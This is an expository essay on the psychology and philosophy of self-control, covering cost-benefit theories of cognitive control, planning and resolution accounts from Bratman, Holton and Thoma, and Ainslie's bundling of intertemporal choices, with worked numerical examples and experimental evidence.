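Suppose someone has 100 units to spend over two periods, U is the square root of spending, and δ is 0.9. Her best plan is to spend about 55 now. Spending 80 on impulse would leave her with a regret of 0.48, and spending 70 would leave her with 0.16. If b is 0.2, she resists the urge to spend 80 but gives in to the urge to spend 70.

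Larger temptations therefore make control more likely in this model, whereas a stronger pull makes Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter give in. This is because b, the effort of attention, stays the same however strong the urge is, while a larger impulse does more damage to the plan. Benhabib and Bisin cite evidence that people are much less prone to overspend large windfalls, which fits their rule. But the spending data don't show what happens in the spender's head, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet used brain imaging to test whether people delay gratification through cognitive control.

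### The expected value of control

Benhabib and Bisin's agent either exerts control or doesn't. In 2013 Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed a more general theory, in which people choose how strongly to exert control by comparing its benefits with its costs. The expected value of control, or EVC, for a possible control signal is

EVC(signal) = Σ P(outcomeᵢ | signal) × value(outcomeᵢ) − cost(signal)

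For each signal, one multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability under that signal, adds up the results, and subtracts the cost of the signal. The person exerts the signal with the highest total. *Weighing the costs and benefits of control*, the abstract of a talk by Shenhav, adds that people choose the kind of control as well as the amount. For example, the dieter might think about her health or look away from the burger.

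Suppose the salad is worth 10 to her and the burger is worth 4. Without control, habit gives her a 27 per cent chance of ordering the salad. Control at intensity c raises this chance to 1/(1 + exp(1 − c)) and subtracts 0.25c² from her payoff. The last column of the table shows the same calculations when a warning from her doctor raises the salad's value to 16.

| Intensity of control | Chance of salad | Cost | EVC, salad worth 10 | EVC, salad worth 16 |
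|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 73% | 1 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 88% | 2.25 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 95% | 4 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

Before the warning, the best of these intensities is 2, which leaves a 27 per cent chance that she chooses the burger. More control would make a lapse less likely, but the extra effort would outweigh the benefit. After the warning, the best intensity is 3, and the chance of a lapse falls to 12 per cent. She can lapse even though she knows that the salad is better and chooses the best intensity of control.

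The expected value of control theory keeps control as a distinct process but removes the unexplained controller. Lyngs and colleagues use the theory to explain what sets the strength of System 2. On their account, a person may fail to put her phone away because she sees little reward in doing so, doubts that trying will work, or thinks the effort is too great.

The theory is easiest to apply when people know the right answer in advance. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" in green ink and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading is automatic, so they need control to say "green", but they already know from the instructions which answer to support. The theory is harder to apply to food choices. Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, point out that one recent extension of the theory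 requires people to estimate which response is more valuable before they decide how much effort to put into it. For someone choosing between two unfamiliar desserts, making that estimate is most of the task. The theory seems more plausible for a dieter who decided on salad before she sat down.

### Effort as a missed opportunity

The formula's cost term also needs explaining. If control doesn't use up a limited resource, it isn't obvious why thinking hard is unpleasant. Robert Kurzban and colleagues suggested in 2013 that effort is an opportunity cost. Someone filling in a tax return can't use the same attention and working memory to plan a holiday, and the feeling of effort tracks the value of what she gives up. The tax return should therefore feel harder when something better is available, even though the sums are the same.

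Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, extend this idea to the choice of how to make a decision. A person can act on a habit or reflex, which is quick but may not suit the situation, or work out what would be best, which takes time and attention. The net value of a way of deciding is the value of the outcome it leads to, minus the value of the resources it uses. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between model-free and model-based methods in learning agents.

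Suppose following a habit earns a person 2 points in one second, and thinking carefully earns her 3 points in three seconds. Thinking earns 1 more point but takes two more seconds. If she typically earns 0.3 points a second, those two seconds are worth 0.6 points, so she should think. If she typically earns 0.8 points a second, they are worth 1.6 points, so she should follow the habit. Whether an impulsive response is a mistake can therefore depend on how rich the environment is.

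Some acts of self-control also occupy resources after the decision. Boureau and colleagues give the example of holding a hand in icy water to earn a payment. The participant has to keep suppressing the reflex to pull it out, so those resources remain occupied for as long as her hand stays in.

One difficulty is that working out whether to deliberate may itself take deliberation, and a person could go on to ask whether that was worthwhile, and so on without end. Information that she hasn't examined yet makes this worse. In *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, people keep reassessing their options as long as the expected gain in confidence justifies the effort, but they can't know in advance how the next piece of information will change the options' values. Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids the regress by using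 rough estimates:

net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

The average reward is what the person usually earns per unit of time, and it represents the opportunity cost. Controllability is how much the person's choice affects the outcome, for instance how much better the best option is than one picked at random. In a canteen where every dish is equally unhealthy, the dieter gains little by deliberating over the menu. People who have learnt that nothing they do matters may stop trying even where trying would help. Boureau and colleagues use this to explain learned helplessness, the passivity that often follows a period of uncontrollable events.

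There is decent evidence that people prefer to avoid mental effort but will trade it against other things. Boureau and colleagues cite experiments in which paying people made them less inclined to avoid mental work, and others that measured how much money people needed before they would choose a demanding task over an easy one. In another experiment, people could divide their time between a demanding task that paid a wage and an easy one that didn't. They responded to changes in the wage much as economists expect workers to.

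The explanation of ego depletion is weaker. Boureau and colleagues suggest that after a demanding task, people expect less benefit from control or estimate a higher opportunity cost, and so try less hard at the next task. But participants in these experiments often receive nothing for performing well, so theorists have to guess the benefit of trying. Boureau and colleagues admit that the opportunity cost is also poorly constrained, and they list as an open question why either quantity should change during an experiment. A theorist who can adjust both after the fact can explain any lapse, and the weighted sum of attributes has the same problem.

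### Shenhav's objection and Berkman's reply

On these cost-benefit theories, people use value to decide how much control to exert. In *The perils of losing control*, a commentary on Berkman and colleagues' identity-value model, Shenhav (2017) argues that the theories can accept this without conceding the model's main point.

Shenhav reads dual-process theories as describing how a person arrives at a response, not which response it is. In the Stroop task, naming the ink takes more control than reading the word, but neither answer is wiser or more virtuous. Someone who has ordered salads for twenty years might likewise need control to order a burger for a friend. Shenhav accepts that dual-process theorists have sometimes claimed too much. But if control is a kind of process, Berkman and colleagues can't refute that view by listing easy ways to choose a salad. Their dieter who notices the tomatoes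 may have needed very little control, but we can't infer anything from that about a dieter who has to fight an urge.

Shenhav also distinguishes deciding how much control to exert from choosing an option. The dieter chooses between a burger and a salad, but she can also change how she chooses, perhaps by attending more to health or by waiting for more evidence. In the earlier evidence-accumulation example, moving the bounds from 1 to 2 gains her 0.15 units of value on average but takes 2.1 more units of time, so waiting is worthwhile only if a unit of time is worth less than about 0.07 to her. Besides the values of the foods, this calculation uses the value of her time and how much waiting improves her accuracy.

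In their reply, Berkman and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that the brain may run several value comparisons in parallel, at different and possibly interacting levels of the control of action. They suggest that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex accumulates the value of mental effort, while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex accumulates the value of the options. Their model now allows for a decision about effort alongside the decision about food.

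After that concession, much of the dispute is about words. Berkman and colleagues use "self-control" to mean any choice that favours a goal over a conflicting alternative, while Shenhav uses it to mean the use of cognitive control. They could agree about everything that happened in the mind of the dieter who noticed the tomatoes and still disagree about whether she had exercised self-control. The claim that nothing is unique about self-control is also weaker if it means only that people evaluate effort as well as food, since Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen had built their theory on that idea in 2013.

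A disagreement remains about whether a single weighted sum is enough. The sum treats effort only as a penalty on the salad's value, whereas in the EVC formula effort also raises the chance of getting the salad, so it matters how well control works. Suppose control is only half as effective for the dieter as in the table above, so that her chance of ordering the salad is 1/(1 + exp(1 − c/2)). The values of the foods and the penalty for each intensity are unchanged, but the best intensity falls from 2 to 1, and she orders the salad only 38 per cent of the time. The simple sum has no term that would predict this drop in effort.

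Researchers could test the difference by varying how much the control task helps while keeping its difficulty and people's ratings of the foods fixed. If people put in less effort when the task helps less, a theory of self-control must include a separate decision about control, even if that decision is also based on value. This result would not show that a person can override her strongest desire, as the older idea of willpower holds. In the EVC theory, she exerts control only when it is worth more to her than the alternatives. The philosopher Chandra Sripada argues instead that a divided mind allows her to resist even when giving in is what she most wants.

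## The view that self-control is keeping to a rational plan

Suppose the dieter decided at breakfast to order a salad for lunch. On the accounts above, that decision matters at lunchtime only if it changes something about her present state, such as the weight she gives to health or the effort of refusing the burger. Some philosophers think it can matter in its own right. In their view, the dieter exercises self-control by carrying out the decision, and she can be rational to do so even if she would now rather have the burger. Their reasons for this differ widely, and most of them have problems.

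### Policies and regret

Much of this work draws on Michael Bratman's theory of intention, which computer scientists have also used to design software agents. Bratman regards people as planning agents. Someone who decides in the morning to work that evening has settled the question, so she can arrange her day around that decision and other people can rely on her. This works only if her intentions are fairly stable, because a person who reopened every decision each hour could never plan around any of them.

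In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) applies the theory to someone who enjoys wine with dinner but likes to work afterwards. One glass doesn't interfere with her work, but a second makes it hard. She prefers one glass to two at dinners in general, so she adopts a policy of having only one. Halfway through dinner, she prefers to have a second glass just this once, though she still prefers one glass as a general pattern.

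Bratman asks whether someone with a policy of stopping at one glass can keep to it and be instrumentally rational, meaning rational relative to her own present ends, cares and commitments. He grants that her present ranking of the options normally determines what it is rational for her to do. The policy puts the burden of proof on any case for breaking it, but it doesn't give her an extra reason to stop at one glass. If it did, people could give themselves a reason to do anything just by intending to do it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. And since people base their policies on what they value, someone who put a policy ahead of her present values would usually be guilty of what Bratman calls "policy worship".

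Bratman thinks the wine drinker can escape this charge because she knows that she would later regret a second glass and would be glad to have stopped at one. Planning agents normally identify with their future points of view, so this knowledge undermines her present ranking, and the presumption in favour of the policy stands. His second argument concerns which of her attitudes represents where she stands. Her wish for another glass concerns only tonight, while her policy organises her thinking and behaviour from week to week. Such continuity is part of what makes someone the same person over time, so the policy may better represent where she stands.

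The appeal to regret also explains why people needn't carry out every plan they make. In Gregory Kavka's puzzle, a person receives a fortune for sincerely intending to drink a toxin that will make her ill for a day. She gets the money beforehand and keeps it whether or not she drinks. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, points out that she would regret drinking the toxin, whereas the wine drinker would be glad to have kept to one glass.

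### Resolutions and refusing to reconsider

Philosophers have traditionally defined weakness of will as acting against one's own judgement of what is best. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton instead defines it as the unreasonable revision of a resolution, which is an intention that someone forms in order to withstand a later contrary desire. If a man accepts every argument for giving up meat but has never intended to do so, his behaviour is odd, but we wouldn't call him weak-willed. We would if he kept vowing to give up meat and kept ordering steak. Most intentions are not resolutions, and *The Normative Power of Resolutions* points out that it would be silly to describe a decision to make pizza instead of pasta as one.

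Holton thinks people usually keep resolutions by using willpower, a distinct faculty that stops them from reconsidering. He bases this partly on the feeling of struggle, which a single comparison of values could also produce, and partly on the disputed experiments on ego depletion. Holton himself warned that the experiments gave no evidence that willpower works by blocking reconsideration. But his explanation of why it is rational to keep a resolution doesn't depend on them.

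He gives the example of a young, healthy smoker. It is in her interest to quit soon, but this morning's cigarette would give her pleasure and do her almost no harm. She has no reason to refuse it if she has resolved to quit next week, but she seems to have one if she has resolved to quit today. The resolution alone appears to create the reason, which looks like bootstrapping.

Holton replies that reconsidering a resolution is different from revising it. The smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when the only thing prompting her is the desire she resolved to resist. If she reopens it anyway, the resolution becomes one consideration among many and may be outweighed. Holton compares her to people living under a god who punishes correct long division. They could train themselves to get the sums wrong, which would be irrational. Refusing to reconsider is like their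 other option, avoiding long division, which would only be inconvenient.

Keeping a decision can therefore be reasonable even if one would change it on reflection. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) describes someone defending a ship who knows only that an attacker is somewhere within a 30-degree arc. With enough time, she could work out the exact position and fire a single missile. But she expects more attacks, so she decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the moment comes, and meanwhile she turns to other work. She wastes missiles to save time, and she would lose that time if she went back to the calculation.

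Holton accepts that some resolutions should be dropped. Someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, would be stubborn to continue once she is desperately thirsty. A more serious limitation of his account is that refusing to reconsider has to be a habit, because a person who stops to ask whether she should reopen the question has already begun to reopen it. So if the dieter has started comparing the burger with the salad, her resolution may no longer settle what she should do.

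### The television case

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, uses a simple example to test whether acting against one's present preferences can be instrumentally rational. Someone is about to take a coffee break and can watch no television, one episode of a show, or two. If she watches none, the break will be dull but she will finish her work. If she watches one, she will enjoy the break and still finish. If she watches two, she won't finish. Her preferences change during the break and then change back:

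| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two episodes |
| After the first episode | Two episodes | One episode | None |
| After the second episode | One episode | None | Two episodes |

She first decides whether to watch anything and then, after one episode, whether to stop. If she follows her preference at the second decision, she will watch another. A sophisticated agent foresees this and realises that her first decision is between no episodes and two. When she makes that first decision, she prefers none to two, so she leaves the television off.

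This result is strange because at all three times she would rather watch one episode than none. Thoma describes her choice as a form of precommitment that involves a sacrifice. She gives up the first episode to avoid watching the second, which she would not need to do if she were able to stop after one. One might therefore think it must be rationally permissible for her to watch one episode and then resist the second.

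### Judging a way of deliberating instead of a single act

Gauthier calls an act rational if the agent would arrive at it by deliberating in the way that best serves the agent's preferences. His original case comes from Hume. Two farmers, A and B, could each use help with the harvest, and A's field ripens first. Each farmer would most like to get help without giving any. His second choice is to exchange help, his third is for both to work alone, and his last is to give help and get none.

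If A simply follows his preferences once his own crop is in, he won't help B, even if B has helped him. B foresees this and doesn't help A, so both work alone. They would do better if A could sincerely assure B that he would help in return. But A can sincerely give that assurance only if he expects to see a reason to keep his word when the time comes.

Gauthier's solution is a rule for keeping assurances. When the time comes to act, the agent compares how well she will do if she keeps her assurance with how well she would have done if she had never given it. She should keep it unless that leaves her worse off. By this rule, A should keep his assurance, because exchanging help is better for him than working alone, as he would have done without it.

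The same rule seems to work for the television viewer if she makes a resolution instead of an assurance. After the first episode, she asks what she would have done without the resolution. She would have watched nothing, and even now she prefers watching one episode to watching none. So she should stop, although she would like to continue.

McClennen reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He defended resolute choice when the agent prefers its outcome to that of sophisticated choice at some moments and considers it at least as good at all others. Watching one episode meets this condition, since the viewer always prefers it to watching none. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the plan has to be defensible both when she makes it and when she acts on it. The defence is that planning ahead saves scarce resources that she values at both times.

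Both arguments depend on what the agent would have done without the resolution. In the earlier choice between 50 units at time T and 100 a day and a half later, a sophisticated agent that can't bind itself takes the 50. At T the larger reward is worth only 40 to it, so keeping a resolution to wait makes it worse off by its preferences at that moment, and neither test supports waiting. But suppose the agent would otherwise have given up 43 of the 100 units to bind itself. The remaining 57 are worth only 22.8 to it at T, so a resolution that keeps all 100 is better both in advance and at T. The arguments therefore support resolve when it replaces a precommitment that requires giving something up, as in the television case, but not in the simplest case of temptation.

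### Thoma's objection that the standard shifts

Thoma argues that Gauthier's reasoning fails even in the television case. Each farmer wants the same things throughout, so the question of which way of deliberating serves his preferences best has a single answer. But the viewer's preferences change, and if preferences are the standard of instrumental rationality, the standard changes with them.

Before the break, the best way for her to deliberate is one that leads her to watch one episode. After the first episode, the best is one that leads her to watch two. Gauthier's rule would not let her resolve to watch two and keep to it, because at the start she prefers watching nothing to watching two. When she is tempted, she would therefore prefer a different rule, so at that moment Gauthier's rule does not meet his own requirement that she deliberate in whichever way she judges best.

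Gauthier later suggested another way to justify resisting. Even while the viewer wants a second episode today, she may want to stop after one tomorrow. She would therefore rather resist every time than give in every time. Thoma replies that the viewer would prefer a third policy, resisting every time except this one. She might adopt a further rule against making exceptions, but while tempted she would want an exception to that too. If she cares about treating similar cases alike, that would give her some reason not to make an exception, but instrumental rationality doesn't require her to care about it.

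McClennen's argument faces a different difficulty. Thoma thinks he is best read as treating the moments of an agent's life as parties who cooperate because each gains. George Ainslie also compares willpower to cooperation within a person, in his account of bargaining between present and future choices. In Thoma's view, the comparison fails however we think of the parties.

If a person is a separate agent at each moment, the agent who must turn off the television never agreed to do so, because she did not exist when her predecessor made the resolution. Thoma compares her to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished the job without asking. It might be kind to return the favour, but the farmer isn't irrational if he doesn't.

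If the moments are stages of one agent, she has changed her mind, and we normally take a person's new preferences to replace her old ones. Suppose B helps A with A's harvest, but then comes to dislike A and wants to bring in his own harvest alone. It would be bizarre for A to insist on helping him. In the same way, the viewer has no reason to honour an arrangement whose beneficiary no longer wants it. Thoma doesn't see how the later stage could be close enough to the earlier one for the resolution to count as its own, yet separate enough that its preferences don't override the earlier ones, as the comparison requires.

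Bratman also rejects the idea of a bargain between earlier and later selves. The self that made a resolution this morning will no longer exist this evening to respond if the later self breaks it, so the two can't hold each other to an agreement.

### The dilemma, and two replies

Thoma concludes that defenders of resolve must choose between two standards of instrumental rationality. If the standard is the agent's preferences, resisting looks irrational unless someone finds a better argument. The alternative is something deeper, such as her underlying desires, which her preferences may misrepresent. If those desires also shift during the break, the same problems return. But if they consistently favour stopping after one episode, she should stop for the ordinary reason that stopping gets her what she really wants, and much of the puzzle disappears.

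Thoma prefers to give up the preference-based standard. People often find on reflection that an overall preference didn't do justice to everything they cared about. On this view, temptation is an error of measurement, much as Socrates thought. It also means the earlier plan isn't always right. Thoma cites Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman in labour who asks for an epidural after resolving not to have one. Her preference during labour may reflect what she cares about better than her resolution did.

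Thoma thinks a plan might still help in one case. The viewer's underlying desires might permit either the ranking she has before the break or the one she has after the first episode, so her preferences could shift without ever being mistaken. But if she foresaw the shift, she would watch nothing, even though both rankings put one episode above none. She could avoid this by sticking to one permissible ranking throughout.

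In later work, Bratman suggests how the agent's present standpoint can matter without making her plan irrelevant. He considers someone who resolves in the morning to have one drink at a party, knowing that by the evening she will think it better to drink heavily. If she keeps her resolution, she seems to act against her own judgement and so fail to govern herself at the party. If she breaks it, she disrupts the connection between her intentions that she needs to govern herself over time. Odysseus's method doesn't help her, because he managed his future behaviour by having himself tied up but did not govern himself while the Sirens sang.

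Bratman answers that she may also care, now, about governing her life over time. If she cares enough, keeping the resolution serves something she values at the party, and her judgement about drinking can shift back. Her other ends may still outweigh this concern. The concern is also more than a liking for consistent behaviour, which Bratman thinks could not by itself explain why willpower matters.

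This is a good account of why many people are rational to keep their resolutions, but it doesn't refute Thoma. If the partygoer's concern for self-government is strong enough, she favours one drink and no longer acts against her overall preference. If she lacks that concern, Bratman gives her no reason to resist. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) also questions whether a second-order intention or desire, such as an intention not to reconsider, can withstand temptation, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so salient. In practice, Bratman's partygoer could likewise lose sight of her concern for self-government just when she needs it.

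Holton's distinction gives planning theorists a different reply. Thoma's tempted viewer prefers a policy with an exception for today, but she notices this only if she reconsiders her resolution. If she has a settled habit of leaving resolutions alone, she turns off the television without comparing policies. She therefore avoids what Holton counts as irrational, which is judging that continuing would be best and then doing something else. But Holton defends the habit on the grounds that people who have it do better at achieving their long-term goals. Thoma could ask why the habit should be judged by those goals when the viewer, at the moment, would rather watch another episode. This reply works best if the viewer's long-term goals represent what she cares about throughout, and in that case Thoma agrees that she should stop watching.

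### Plans for people who will be tempted

Some self-control problems involve no change of preference. *Managing Temptation* (Williamson 2024) describes an author who has 30 days to write a paper but puts off writing to play a video game. However many days he has played, he would rather play one more than write. But he would rather never play than play for all 30 days and write nothing. These preferences are cyclic, so following them one day at a time leads him to an outcome he ranks below never playing. He can avoid this by planning to play for 10 days and then stop.

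Williamson argues that someone with preferences like these should carry out the plan, provided that neither his preferences nor his beliefs have changed. This is a much weaker claim than the ones Thoma attacks. It implies nothing about the television viewer, whose preferences change, and Thoma's objection about shifting standards doesn't obviously apply to the author, whose preferences stay the same. A plan is most clearly useful in the author's case, because his preferences alone don't determine when he should stop.

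The author may still play on day 11. Andreou attributes some such lapses to micromanagement, in which a person keeps second-guessing a plan she was right to adopt. Williamson agrees that this happens but thinks it is only part of the explanation. An author who deliberated well on day 11 would take his plan into account and stop playing. If he plays on, something else must be moving him, such as the pull of a bright screen. Because that pull keeps him from following his plan, he can't fully identify with the pull, even though he endorses his liking for the game.

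Williamson holds that since people give in to temptation, their plans should anticipate when they are likely to. Keeping to plans is compatible with the foresight of a sophisticated agent. A schedule that would produce an excellent paper if followed perfectly may be a bad plan for someone who won't follow it. If the author in the example expects to ignore his own deadline, he might do better to plan on lending the console to a friend on day 10.

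Williamson also recommends habits that make people deliberate less often, but doubts that they are enough. Someone writing a book over a year should review her plan now and then, and she will probably do so on days when she would rather not write. She then needs some way to resist temptation in the moment, so good planning reduces the need for self-control but doesn't remove it.

### What a past decision adds

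Two smokers could have the same desires, the same beliefs about their health and the same cigarette in front of them, and differ only in that one has resolved to quit today and the other next week. If a theorist adds up only taste, health and effort, the cigarette has the same value for both. On Holton's account, though, only the first smoker has a reason not to reconsider whether to smoke it.

A value-based theorist could add an attribute for keeping one's word to oneself. Holton considers a version of this idea in which people keep resolutions because they strongly desire to be resolute. He objects that this desire would often have to be almost a fetish. On his own account, a weak desire to be resolute may be enough if the person has the willpower to act on it. The value-based theorist can reply that effort and attention also affect the sum, so the two smokers' behaviour alone may not show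 which theory is correct.

The planning view differs more clearly in what it counts as a mistake. Bratman borrows an example from Sartre, in which a young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He can't rank loyalty to her against loyalty to his country. Suppose he decides to stay, later decides to fight, and each time acts on a value he holds. A theorist who looks only at his values at the moment of choice can find nothing wrong with either decision. Bratman thinks the man governs his life less well by switching than he would have by keeping to his first decision, even though neither option was better when he made it.

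## The view that self-control is bargaining between present and future choices

The psychiatrist George Ainslie agrees with Berkman and colleagues that people choose whatever they value most at the time. But he thinks that a smoker who is trying to quit is often weighing more than one cigarette. If she smokes it, she will have less reason to believe that she can quit, so she also loses part of her prospect of better health. On Ainslie's account, a person resists a temptation when the rewards she expects from resisting it, together with those she expects from her later choices, outweigh it. He does not think the will is a separate faculty with a strength of its own.

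### Adding up a series of choices

Bundling means treating a present choice as settling a series of similar future choices. Suppose the hyperbolic agent, with k at 1 per day, chooses between 50 units at time T and 100 units a day and a half later. The same choice recurs every three days, and at T the agent must pick one option for the whole series. It discounts each reward according to its delay and adds up the discounted values.

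| Choices in the series | Value of taking 50 each time | Value of waiting for 100 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 78.6 |

In a single choice, the agent values the smaller reward 10 units more than the larger one. The next three choices are further off, so an extra day and a half matters less, and the agent values the larger reward more by 5.7, 4.6 and 3.7 units. These differences total 14 units, so with all four choices at stake the agent prefers to wait, even though it is as impatient as before and the first 50 units are available immediately.

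An exponential discounter that prefers one option in a single choice also prefers it in any series of identical choices, so bundling makes no difference. With δ at 0.6, it values the 100 units at 46.5 and takes the 50. Over four choices, the totals are 59.2 for waiting and 63.6 for taking the smaller reward, the same ratio as in the single choice.

The economists' curve with the extra fraction β gives an intermediate result. With β at 0.8 and δ at 0.7, the smaller reward is worth more in a single choice (50 against 46.9), but waiting is worth slightly more when four choices are bundled (70.3 against 70.0). If δ is 0.6, the smaller reward is worth more in every pair, so no amount of bundling helps. Ainslie accepts that bundling can work with this curve, but only for someone who already discounts the future fairly gently. He thinks people are born impatient and have to learn patience, so a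 theory of self-control shouldn't assume it. The pure hyperbola doesn't need that assumption, because it falls so slowly at long delays that distant rewards still add up.

### Why today's choice affects the rest

In ordinary life, the agent doesn't have to choose for the whole series at once, so it can resolve to be patient later and still give in today. At T it would most like to take the 50 now and wait on the three later occasions, a plan worth 88.6. Thoma's tempted television viewer wants to make this kind of exception, and O'Donoghue and Rabin expected procrastinators to reason in the same way.

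Ainslie answers that a person can't be sure how she will choose next week, and that her best evidence is how she chooses now. If she makes an exception today, she has to wonder whether she will make another next time. He calls this recursive self-prediction, because her forecast of her own behaviour helps determine that behaviour.

The 50/100 example shows how much her forecast has to change. Waiting today loses her 10 units. Waiting on all three later occasions, instead of giving in on all three, is worth 14.0 units to her now. Let d be the difference that today's choice makes to her estimate of the chance that she will wait on each later occasion. She prefers to wait today if

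14.0 × d > 10

so d must be above 0.71. If she thinks she will wait 90 per cent of the time after waiting today, but only 10 per cent of the time after giving in, she waits. With nine later choices at stake instead of three, d needs to be only about 0.37. A longer series makes a weaker precedent sufficient.

Ainslie and John Monterosso illustrate the same point with a smoker who craves a cigarette while trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, smoking this one seems harmless. In both cases d is zero. She has a reason to refuse only if her future smoking is still in doubt.

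Ainslie compares this situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party gains by letting the other down but both do better if neither does. Bratman objected that an earlier self no longer exists to respond when a later one breaks their agreement. In Ainslie's version, nobody has to retaliate. A recovering alcoholic avoids a single drink because it would make her less confident that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she has little reason not to get drunk tonight.

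### Personal rules, excuses and lapses

People often turn such a series into a personal rule, like never drinking alone or never touching savings. The rule determines which choices count as tests, so a tempted person has an incentive to find a reason why it doesn't cover the present case. Ainslie gives the example of an alcoholic who reasons that a drink on New Year's Eve wouldn't threaten her sobriety for the rest of the year. But she could say the same about her birthday, then a friend's birthday, and then Saturdays. He argues that people would have no motive to look for such exceptions if they didn't treat their choices as precedents.

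Some rules are easier to defend than others. There is a clear line between some smoking and none, but a dieter has to eat something and can always redraw the boundary of her diet. Ainslie thinks this helps explain why most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics recover, while only about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The comparison is only suggestive, because these figures come from separate studies published between 1975 and 2002, and eating differs from smoking in many other ways.

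A lapse can end a rule because it lowers the value of waiting at the next choice. Suppose someone with three later choices ahead of her has kept her rule for months. She puts her chance of waiting on each later occasion at 95 per cent if she waits today and 10 per cent if she doesn't. That difference is worth 11.9 units, more than the 10 she would lose by waiting, so she should wait, but on a bad day she gives in anyway. When the next choice comes, she trusts herself less and thinks waiting would raise her chance only to 50 per cent. The difference is now worth 5.6 units, so she prefers the smaller reward even though the rewards haven't changed.

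Someone in this position may limit the damage by giving up on one kind of occasion, for example by deciding that she has to smoke after meals. This protects her rule at other times, but the habit then feels involuntary. She may also avoid noticing her lapses. A person who fears lapses may instead avoid anything that could later look like one. Ainslie traces some compulsive behaviour to this, so willpower of this kind can make someone miserable even when it works.

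### Experiments on bundled choices

In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) tested whether choosing for a whole series of rewards makes rats more patient. Eight rats chose between a lever that delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar water immediately and one that delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions each press produced one reward. In others it produced the chosen reward three times in a row, with the same delay each time. Over 72 sessions, the rats chose the delayed reward more often when each press produced three rewards. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, so that neither lever was strongly preferred.

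The rats presumably didn't treat their choices as precedents, so the result suggests that adding up discounted rewards is enough to produce the effect. However, each press in the bundled sessions also earned three times as much sugar water. The larger amount matters more in human experiments, because people tend to discount large amounts less steeply than small ones.

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed that confound. They asked 252 adults online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting immediately and $1,000 starting after a delay, which they adjusted until the two options seemed about equally good. The money came as one payment or in three or nine instalments, but the totals stayed the same. After excluding 30 people who failed attention checks, they found these average delays:

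| Payments in each option | Delay at which the options were equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days |
| 9 | 715 days |

An exponential discounter would have given the same answer in all three conditions. A hyperbolic discounter who would wait 266 days for a single payment would wait roughly 410 and 650 days in the other two, which is close to what people chose. Individuals varied too much for Stein and Madden to conclude that the predictions and the data were statistically equivalent. Someone with the economists' β curve would also wait longer for instalments, so the experiment is stronger evidence against exponential discounting than for the pure hyperbola.

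In all these experiments, the researchers did the bundling. Ainslie's theory also requires people to do it for themselves, by treating a free choice as a sign of later ones. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this in 2001. They first used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger delayed one. One group then made five separate choices, a week apart. Another group chose once for all five weeks. A third chose freely each week, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. As Ainslie reports, far more students waited for the larger sum when they chose for all five weeks at once than when they made separate choices, and the third group fell in between. The experimenters found the same order with slices of pizza.

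The effect of the suggestion is less well established than the effect of choosing all at once. Stein and Madden point out that it was statistically significant for pizza but not for money. Hofmeyr and colleagues repeated the money version in 2010 with students, half of them smokers, who made four choices at two-week intervals. The suggestion made the smokers more patient but not the non-smokers, who may already have been using a similar strategy. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, counts three of four bundling experiments as successful. But students who are told that their choice predicts all the others may also guess which choice the experimenter would approve of. Ainslie concedes that direct evidence for self-prediction is hard to get, and that the best argument for his theory may be its parsimony.

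### Willpower as a reputation with oneself

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave a more formal version of personal rules in 2004. In their model, people don't know exactly how strong their future urges will be, and they remember past actions better than past feelings. Someone who ate the cake last week can't recall how hungry she was, so she treats having eaten it as evidence about her willpower. Each choice can therefore raise or lower her reputation with herself.

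A simplified example shows how this could produce the precedent that Ainslie needs. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be strong-willed, and wait 90 per cent of the time, or weak-willed, and wait 30 per cent of the time. If she waits today, the probability that she is strong-willed rises to 75 per cent, and she expects to wait 75 per cent of the time on later occasions. If she gives in, the probability falls to 12.5 per cent, and she expects to wait only 37.5 per cent of the time. The difference, d, is 0.375. In the 50/100 example, that is just enough to make her wait if she faces nine later choices, but much too little if she faces only three.

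A person who was almost certain of her willpower would learn little from one lapse, so she would have less to lose by it. This fits Ainslie's remark that people who have been good for a while may ask less of themselves. It complicates any simple claim that confidence strengthens the will.

Bénabou and Tirole accept most of Ainslie's bargaining model but start from the β curve instead of the hyperbola. Ainslie thinks this makes their argument needlessly indirect, because they have to assume that people remember past urges poorly to explain why people must infer their willpower from their past actions. But the assumption seems plausible in itself, and it clarifies what a person learns from a lapse.

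### Evidence or influence?

Bratman objects that a present choice could be evidence of later choices without causing them. Suppose that when his wine drinker has a second glass, she usually has one the next night too. Both choices might reflect how much she likes wine. Refusing tonight's glass would then be evidence that she will refuse tomorrow's, but it would not help her do so.

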